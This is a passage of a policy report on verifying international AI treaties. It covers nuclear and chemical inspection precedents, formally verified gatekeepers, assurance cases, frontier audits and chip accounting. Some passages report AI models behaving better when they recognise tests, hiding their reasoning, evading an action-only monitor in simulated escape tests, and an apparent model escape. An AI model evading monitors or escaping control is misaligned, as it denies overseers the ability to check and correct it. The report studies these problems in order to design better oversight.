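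Neither of the bodies that inspired the design therefore has a comparable trigger. The closest precedent is the power of IAEA staff to ask for a special inspection or complementary access without waiting for a government to complain. Staff still use their judgement about when to ask, whereas an automatic trigger would commit the organisation to act on whatever its instruments detected.

How well that works would depend on the rate of false alarms, which are also a problem in the IAEA's plutonium accounting. Suppose the network watched 1,000 data centres, and each month 1 per cent of them did something that looked suspicious but was harmless, such as taking on a large new customer. That would mean 120 needless inspections a year, more than half the OPCW's industry total for 2025. A higher threshold for inspection would reduce the number but also make cheating easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues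 recognise that somebody still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers.

A trigger also does not guarantee quick access. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the OPCW's visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Computing evidence could disappear faster, since deleting a log takes seconds.

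Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why AI is harder to verify. First, the same hardware serves harmless and harmful uses, as Horowitz and Kahn also note. Second, AI companies pay far more than inspectorates do. Third, AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the procedures agreed for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work.

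They also want states to be free to use their own satellites and intelligence to check on an AI treaty. The test-ban treaty, which is multilateral, already has a clause protecting such methods. In the text that the CTBTO publishes, members may not interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", and an AI treaty could copy that wording. The clause contradicts their claim that this protection would be new in a multilateral agreement. They base the claim on the data, where all ten clauses that forbid such interference are in bilateral agreements.

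### Tools without a system around them

A tool that works well inside the IAEA may be of little use outside it. The IAEA (2016) wrote in a guide for governments that states' declarations "form the basis for IAEA verification activities". *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* explains that the agency's analysts read scientific papers and satellite images largely to check whether those declarations are complete. An article about an unknown enrichment plant matters because the state had a duty to declare the plant, whereas the owner of an unknown data centre found through an AI database might have had no duty to report it.

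The history of the two easier tools supports this objection. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) lists open-source collection and the reporting scheme among the measures the agency introduced in the 1990s under its existing legal authority. Neither tool needed a new treaty, but only because states had already been making compulsory declarations for about two decades. Voluntary reports are also easier to interpret when they supplement compulsory ones. When all reporting is voluntary, readers cannot tell whether a company that publishes no incidents had none or chose not to report them.

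Krawec's account of why the IAEA works makes the same problem hard to avoid, since a single tool has nothing to be checked against. She proposes building all three streams for AI: public sources, voluntary disclosures, and measurements or inspections by third parties. Until the third stream exists, researchers could still compare what a company publishes with other evidence, such as its chip purchases or the size of its buildings. They might catch a false statement this way, but not something the company left out. Krawec claims only that the database would improve awareness, reveal trends and record incidents, which is reasonable but falls well short of verifying a treaty.

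The objection also assumes that checking must start from declarations, but arms control has sometimes managed without them. Belfield recalls that the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the first agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence. He also notes that the IAEA did not adopt its model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, until thirteen years after its founding. Baker and four colleagues describe six largely independent layers of AI verification, any one of which could check compliance alone if fully developed.

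The test-ban monitoring network is the best example of a verification tool operating before its treaty is in force. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, so the network operates provisionally. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists 301 stations installed by mid-2025, 292 of them certified. The organisation's head said the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, Rudaw reports.

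This shows that monitoring can begin before a treaty is binding, but not that it can work without institutions. The CTBTO had 340 staff and a budget of $139 million in 2025, and 187 states had signed the underlying treaty. Until the treaty is in force, nobody can request an on-site inspection, even if the network detects a suspicious tremor.

The comparison is weakest in how the AI network would gather data. An underground explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries whether or not the responsible government cooperates, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellites can detect a large data centre and perhaps the heat it gives off, and Krawec suggests more research on using thermal and radar images to estimate its activity. But electricity records belong to utilities and cloud records to the companies that rent out the chips, so most of the proposed network would depend on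 governments being willing to make these companies hand over the data.

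## The view that AI models themselves should be certified, by proof or by assurance case

Checks on chips and training runs do not show whether the resulting models are safe, so some people want an international agreement to require evidence about the models as well. The licensing that Yoshua Bengio asked for would depend on such evidence.

Evidence that an AI model is safe now comes mostly from tests, in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous and the developer fixes the faults they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot show that a powerful model is safe, because the testers may have missed something. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Tests are also misleading if a model can recognise them and behave better during them. The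 paper argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to supply positive evidence of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. This evidence could be a mathematical proof or an assurance case.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Outsiders can check either result, which holds only as far as the world model is correct. In many versions, the AI system can only propose actions, and a gatekeeper allows only those that pass the check.

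Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a chemical tank, which must never exceed 100 degrees. Each minute the system chooses a change of u degrees, which can be negative. The world model is

next temperature = current temperature + u + d

where d covers everything else that affects the tank, such as the weather. The engineers do not try to predict d. They assume only that it never adds more than 1 degree a minute. The gatekeeper allows a change only if the current temperature + u + 1 is no more than 100. At 95 degrees, it would allow a rise of 4 degrees but not 5.

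The tank starts at or below 100 degrees. If it is at or below 100 in any minute, the gatekeeper's rule keeps it there in the next, even if d takes its highest value, so the temperature never exceeds 100. The gatekeeper can always allow some action, because cooling by 1 degree satisfies the rule at any permitted temperature. This proof does not depend on how the AI system chooses u, so it holds even if nobody understands the system or if it chooses u to overheat the tank.

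But the proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the tank can reach 102 degrees even if the proof is correct. The AI system could also let the tank freeze without violating the specification. Someone also has to show that the equation describes this particular tank and that the gatekeeper controls the heater.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose the chance that d exceeds 1 degree is one in a million each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof guarantees only a 59 per cent chance that the tank stays within its limit all year. If the chance is one in a billion each minute, the guaranteed chance rises to 99.95 per cent. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends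 on ε, which engineers have to estimate from experience because they cannot prove it.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a stricter scheme in which software carries its own proof. Special chips would check the proof and refuse to run any program without one. They compare this to the approval of new medicines, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. They expect the approved programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, because the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code. A treaty on these terms would forbid practically every leading model today. The gatekeeper version is less drastic because it checks what a system proposes to do and doesn't have to examine its inner workings.

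### Why a proof might suit rivals

A government that receives an inspector's report has to trust the inspector, but it can check a proof itself, with its own program on its own computers, even if the proof comes from an enemy or an untrustworthy AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a general-purpose proof checker of only 300 lines, which each government's experts could read in full. Dalrymple and colleagues see proof checking as a way for countries to coordinate with little trust in each other.

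Checking a proof can also be far quicker than finding one. Mathematicians had sought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released one he had found with the company's Claude model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The community of Lean users certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independently written checker verified the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that people could be sure the proof was correct before anyone understood it.

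The Lean community's procedure would suit a treaty quite well. Its members confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved exactly the right statement, then ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Alpöge could not have worded the statement to make his task easier, because it was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree on a specification before any developer submitted a proof, and each could write its own checker.

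Sutherland also confirmed that the Riemann proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, but a proof about an AI system would need many more assumptions. Each assumption in the system's world model, such as the limit of 1 degree on d, works like an extra axiom, and a proof checker cannot verify that it is true. Rival governments would have to agree on all of these assumptions, which would take scientific judgement and probably a lot of negotiation.

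### The critics' case

Proving that a general-purpose AI model is safe would require a precise statement of what "safe" means, and nobody has one, a difficulty Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could choose something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system optimizing for that measure may satisfy it while still causing harm.

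The critic Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions of the world, which are always simplified and uncertain. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group that wrote the 2024 paper, quotes his example of the Perseverance rover. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing computer's software was free of certain design errors. They did not prove that the rover would land on Mars, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed. Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier to find, but he thinks it is harder to describe the world and define what is safe, which must be done first. He argues that if only a superintelligent AI could overcome these difficulties, the solution would come too late.

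Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doubts that such software could be a competitive replacement for general-purpose AI.

The reply is that a world model does not have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The engineers in the tank example never predicted d because they needed only an upper limit. The reply applies the same idea to viruses. Instead of simulating a human body to show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it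 is a much smaller task than the critics describe.

The reply rebuts the claim that modelling has to be perfect, but it does less to solve the problem of specification. A test for viruses that can enter human cells would let through a crop disease or the gene for a poison. Each narrow specification leaves gaps like this, and people who want to cause harm would look for them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. That seems plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no human could read. Rival governments could not then agree on the model's assumptions, because neither would understand them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a system for which no proof of safety exists must have a flaw that a powerful AI could eventually exploit, since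 a computer has only a finite number of states. This reasoning applies to the computer as described mathematically, so it does not help if the description is wrong.

The reply's most important concession is that guaranteed safe AI does not look promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. But governments worry most about general-purpose models that work in language. A treaty could require companies to use such models only behind gatekeepers, each with a narrow task, but that would forbid most of what people currently use them for.

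### Where the work stood in 2026

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In November 2025 it dropped plans to develop its own specialised AI systems. Its then director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

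A new version of the plan followed in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million to tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. She also says that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited researchers to propose the most ambitious security-critical systems they could verify with current methods.

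Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications can be short and clear, such as a rule that nobody can log in without the right password. Formal verification has also succeeded there before. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips, which the proofs did not cover.

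Progress since 2023 has been uneven in the way Dickson expected. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, as the Riemann result shows. But that result needed no model of the physical world, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can help people specify safety. Ammann recognises that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to focus more on checking the specifications and assumptions. She adds that a proof's value is limited by "the set of parties willing to act on it".

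Formal verification may therefore be more useful to a treaty when applied to the inspectors' equipment than when used to certify models. The reply to the critics suggests proving that a cluster of chips has not exceeded an agreed amount of computing during a training run. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time. Governments could state these properties precisely, and proving them would strengthen the hardware controls that other proposals rely on.

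### How an assurance case works

An assurance case does not need a mathematical specification. It is usually laid out as a tree, with a claim about a particular system in a particular use at the top. An argument divides that claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

A company that wants to release a model as a programming assistant might make the main claim that the release would not give criminals substantial help in attacking computer networks. It could argue that safeguards make the model refuse nearly all harmful requests, that a separate monitor catches most of the rest, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards or the monitor. The evidence might be the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, trials of the monitor, and a report on the company's security. A reviewer can question any piece of evidence, or object that the argument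 has overlooked a way of causing harm.

Some of the argument may be numerical. If the safeguards and the monitor each miss 1 harmful request in 100, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, provided the two fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Much of a reviewer's work is looking for such hidden connections.

A proof can serve as one piece of evidence in an assurance case. A company might have a formal proof that the software isolating the model has no bugs of a certain type, and rely on tests and judgement for everything else. This is probably the most realistic role for proofs in certifying general-purpose models.

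Because assurance cases rely on judgement, they can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had tended to assume the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years.

In November 2026, OpenAI adopted safety cases for its own models. Under the policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The first review matters because a model can be dangerous before release, as the July escape showed. But OpenAI is still judging its own work, so a rival government would have little reason to accept the result.

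### Who would judge the case

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. A separate body would supervise the auditors.

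An audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence it deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

| Level | What it involves | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Feasible, and recommended as the baseline for all frontier AI |
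| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Customers, investors and insurers might be satisfied with AAL-2, because companies that deceive them risk lawsuits and lost business. In a treaty between rivals, each government has to consider that the other might help its companies deceive the auditors, so it would want something close to AAL-4. Auditors cannot yet provide assurance that strong.

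*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation, along with legal powers to obtain access to models. Britain has one of the best-known government institutes for testing AI, but British law does not guarantee the evidence that an assurance case would need.

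Some of this evidence is also getting weaker. Developers can often look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what it reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

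These models were following instructions, so the results do not show that they would evade monitors without being told to. Still, an assurance case that relies on a monitor has to show that the model could not evade it. That claim is becoming harder to support, and auditors could not simply reuse last year's argument for a new model. The tank's gatekeeper does not have this weakness, because its proof holds however the AI system reasons. But gatekeepers of this kind work only where somebody can write the specification.

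### The comparison with the IAEA's conclusion

The IAEA's broader conclusion about a state is structured much like an assurance case. A claim about the whole country rests on smaller claims about what the agency looked for and did not find, and analysts judge whether the evidence is enough rather than prove the conclusion mathematically.

| | Formal proof | Assurance case | IAEA broader conclusion |
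|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system, as modelled, meets a written specification | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | All nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities |
| Period | As long as the assumptions hold | From now on, until something important changes | The past year |
| Who can check it | Anyone with a checker can check the deduction | Experts with access to the company | Agency analysts with access to the state |
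| Likely mistake | A false assumption or an incomplete specification | An overlooked danger or a misleading test | Secret material that nobody found |

The IAEA's experience is some evidence that governments will accept a judgement without a proof. They have accepted the agency's judgements for decades, although it openly says that it cannot offer absolute assurance. If the members of an AI treaty could agree on a competent body and a fair procedure, they would not have to wait for a mathematical definition of safety.

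The IAEA has an easier task in two ways, though. It reports on what a state did with its material over the past year, while a certificate for a model is a prediction about what the model will do, often in untested situations. The agency also has better evidence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, emphasise that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that each side's experts can confirm. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are studying models' internal components to work out how models function, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

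Without agreed measurements, two expert panels could read the same assurance case and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. A government whose company failed certification could then blame politics, and the accusation would be hard to disprove.

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' systems of AI regulation rather than models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. National regulators would oversee AI companies. To give countries a reason to join, members would refuse to import goods that an uncertified country had made with AI, and could stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to it.

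This resembles the way the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' supervision of air safety without inspecting every airline. International auditors would need to know whether a regulator had enough staff, legal powers and independence, and whether it had ever stopped a company from releasing a model. They could learn most of this without access to model weights or trade secrets. Countries could also update their technical rules as AI changed without renegotiating the treaty.

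National regulators would face the same difficulty in judging models, and they have no better way of solving it. They might also be lenient with companies that their own governments regard as strategic assets. The trade penalties would work well against a small country that needed foreign chips and markets, but much less well against the United States or China. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces used models that no regulator had examined.

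## Does AI have anything that can be counted like uranium?

Inspectors could count AI chips more exactly than they can measure plutonium, but they would learn less from the count. A government that builds a plutonium bomb has to take the plutonium from some stock, which leaves that stock short, but it could train a forbidden AI model and still have all its chips.

Bomb materials suit accountancy because they are scarce, conserved, measurable and necessary to make a weapon. The table applies the same tests to five things in AI that inspectors might try to count.

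| | Scarce? | Conserved? | Measurable? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes, one by one | Yes, but in falling numbers |
| Compute | Yes, for now | No, an idle hour is lost | Only roughly with today's chips | Yes, but in falling amounts |
| Electricity | No | It leaves no stock to check | Yes, at a known site | Yes |
| Weights | Only while secret | No, anyone with the file can copy it | Nobody can count the copies | Yes, to run a model |
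| Dangerous capability | Only briefly | No | Poorly | It is the danger itself |

### Counting the chips

A chip is a discrete item with a serial number, so a data centre's recorded inventory should match a physical count exactly, as it does for sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

Verifying a declared chip count would not take many inspectors. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips, but its owner has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere and left dummies in the racks. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who tested 230 chips at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to test about 2,300 for the same chance. They could recognise a dummy electronically, because Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at the factory and a dummy could not sign a message with the right key.

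Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method in which trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

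AI chips are still scarce enough to track. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of that capacity. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI's growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A register could therefore start with the records of a few sellers and owners.

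Rapid growth would help a new register by shrinking the share of chips that predate it. Stanford HAI found that world AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, the older chips would make up only about 9 per cent of capacity two years after the register opened. But if 17 million H100-equivalents were already in use when it opened, its operators would still have to find them all.

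Nobody has a register of the world's AI chips today, so outsiders estimate the stock from company accounts, prices and news reports. The uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two, far more than the 1 per cent error the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant. Much of the difference comes from access, because chip companies know how many chips they sold and a treaty could make them disclose it.

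### Chips that never reach the register

Random sampling cannot find undeclared chips, and the record of American export controls suggests that many chips would go undeclared if buyers had a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

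The researchers made the estimate in two ways. They got a median of about 530,000 from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal supply chains, and about 700,000 from the number of dealers in China's grey market and the volume each one handled. The combined figure has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice, and the researchers thought the detected share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

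C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It says this almost certainly understates the total, because it could count only chips named in the records.

One case closely resembles material unaccounted for (MUF). Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 chips is 37 per cent of the imports, and measurement error cannot explain it. But nobody has proved where those chips are, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none went to China. As with the plutonium dust at Tokai, the accounts revealed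 a discrepancy that only an investigation could explain.

Chip smuggling might be less of a problem under a treaty than it has been under export controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to look for them. If China joined a treaty that also limited its rivals, they would have more reason to look. But a government that wanted to cheat could run the smuggling itself.

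### What the chips were doing

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is used to make the product but does not become part of it. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure the uranium that enters and leaves. A training run takes in data and electricity and produces a file, and inspectors can't check the inputs against the output in the same way. Owning chips therefore proves little, so inspectors have to find out how the owner used them.

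Even a small gap in the count matters, because missing chips can keep working for years. Suppose that 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000 chips goes uncounted. Each of the 1,000 missing chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Together they deliver

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

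That is three times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and the hidden cluster would cross that limit after 29 days. But the same figure is less than a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> operations that the Pause Button proposal gives as an example ceiling. Whether a 1 per cent error is tolerable therefore depends on where the treaty sets its threshold.

The next table shows what a secret 90-day run would need under the same assumptions. The power figures are based on about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the average at a large Anthropic–Amazon data centre that Epoch AI estimates at 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts.

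| Size of run (operations) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (limit in the MIRI draft) | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (example ceiling for the Pause Button) | 3,200 | 5 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 50 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4) | 160,000 | 250 MW |

The smuggled chips in China would be enough for any of these runs if one owner had them all, but they appear to have gone to many different buyers. But distance between chips is becoming less of an obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

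A cheat could also hide a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, where counting the chips would not detect it. A centre with 100,000 chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would use 0.13 per cent of that. Inspectors could look for the extra run by comparing the work the chips did with the work the owner declared. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, with the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms as in the Rokkasho example, they would need a standard error of 0.04 per cent of the centre's capacity. Rokkasho would need 0.03 per cent to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium. Compute therefore has the same accounting problem as plutonium in a large reprocessing plant, even though chips are as easy to count as fuel assemblies.

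An owner could disguise a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. One analysis cited in the hardware paper calculates that a developer could have presented the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as 58 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. Splitting a run does not reduce the total, so inspectors who add up the work done on all the chips are harder to fool than inspectors who compare each run with a threshold.

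Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but 1,000 extra chips at the Anthropic–Amazon site would raise its power use by only 0.14 per cent. Inspectors also cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. Researchers who combined power with network traffic and other signals identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but the owners in their tests were not trying to deceive them.

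### How ready the tools are

A reliable meter on each chip would solve much of the problem at declared sites. The H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and power, but inspectors could not rely on the readings. Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale. Physical inspections, export controls and coarse power monitoring are "currently deployable". A chip registry and software-based location checks are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. On-chip meters, hardware off-switches and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model "require R&D", because nobody has a working prototype good enough for a treaty. The most ambitious idea, chips that start a large run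 only after several governments have signed for it, is "speculative".

The tools for counting chips are therefore nearly ready, unlike those for measuring what the chips did. The paper's main finding is that a multilateral treaty depends most on the less mature tools. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2026, they would be widespread enough between about 2031 and 2034. The paper suggests that chip manufacturing may become too dispersed for such mechanisms to be imposed by 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one.

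One engineer made the ratings from published work, without a panel of experts, and the closing dates are even rougher. Secret projects at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The paper also argues persuasively that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could probably open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could find signs of it afterwards, as they do with a broken seal. A hidden flaw that a government inserted at the factory would be more dangerous because every chip in the production run would have it.

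### Why there is no significant quantity for AI

The IAEA can use 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change. But the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year as researchers find better algorithms and data.

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found it falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says almost all the evidence points to a fall of several times a year, "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, calculating that the compute needed halves every two months. That figure is an average over several levels of capability, weighted by judgement.

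The choice of estimate greatly affects any threshold. The table shows how long it would take until a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today needs only 10<sup>24</sup>. By then, a secret developer could get it in 90 days with 320 chips instead of 32,000.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 1 per cent of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
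| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to think that small developers would benefit less than the table implies. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If later gains also depend on scale, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would get only part of them. However, the result for those years is partly an extrapolation, and it does not show that future improvements will follow the same pattern.

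Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings more harmless work under the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if progress allowed one consumer graphics card to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. The European Union already has this difficulty with its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Unlike the significant quantity set for plutonium, this figure draws objections from opposite directions. Some experts want to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> because leading models now use so much more compute, while others call it obsolete because much cheaper models can reason well.

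Capability can also come from compute that developers use after training. A model that works on a problem for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best, can do things it cannot do in a single quick attempt. A limit on training compute would not cover this extra compute. It would also miss most fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

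Using models this way is becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms alone cut it about 3-fold a year. Hardware matters too, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An inspector who counted only operations per second would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

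A treaty could avoid these problems by limiting dangerous capability directly, but that would require measuring it, and Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Capabilities also spread soon after the first developer achieves them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models with freely available weights had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October.

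### Research that needs few chips

Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, examines how inspectors could check its restrictions on research, and the evidence on using chips to do this is discouraging. He cites an earlier study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 from Meta and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers developed about half of those methods with less than the equivalent of 8 H100s, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total.

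That is below both of the draft's limits for unmonitored work, 16 H100-equivalents and 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Lowering the limits would not help much, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 chips in the world.

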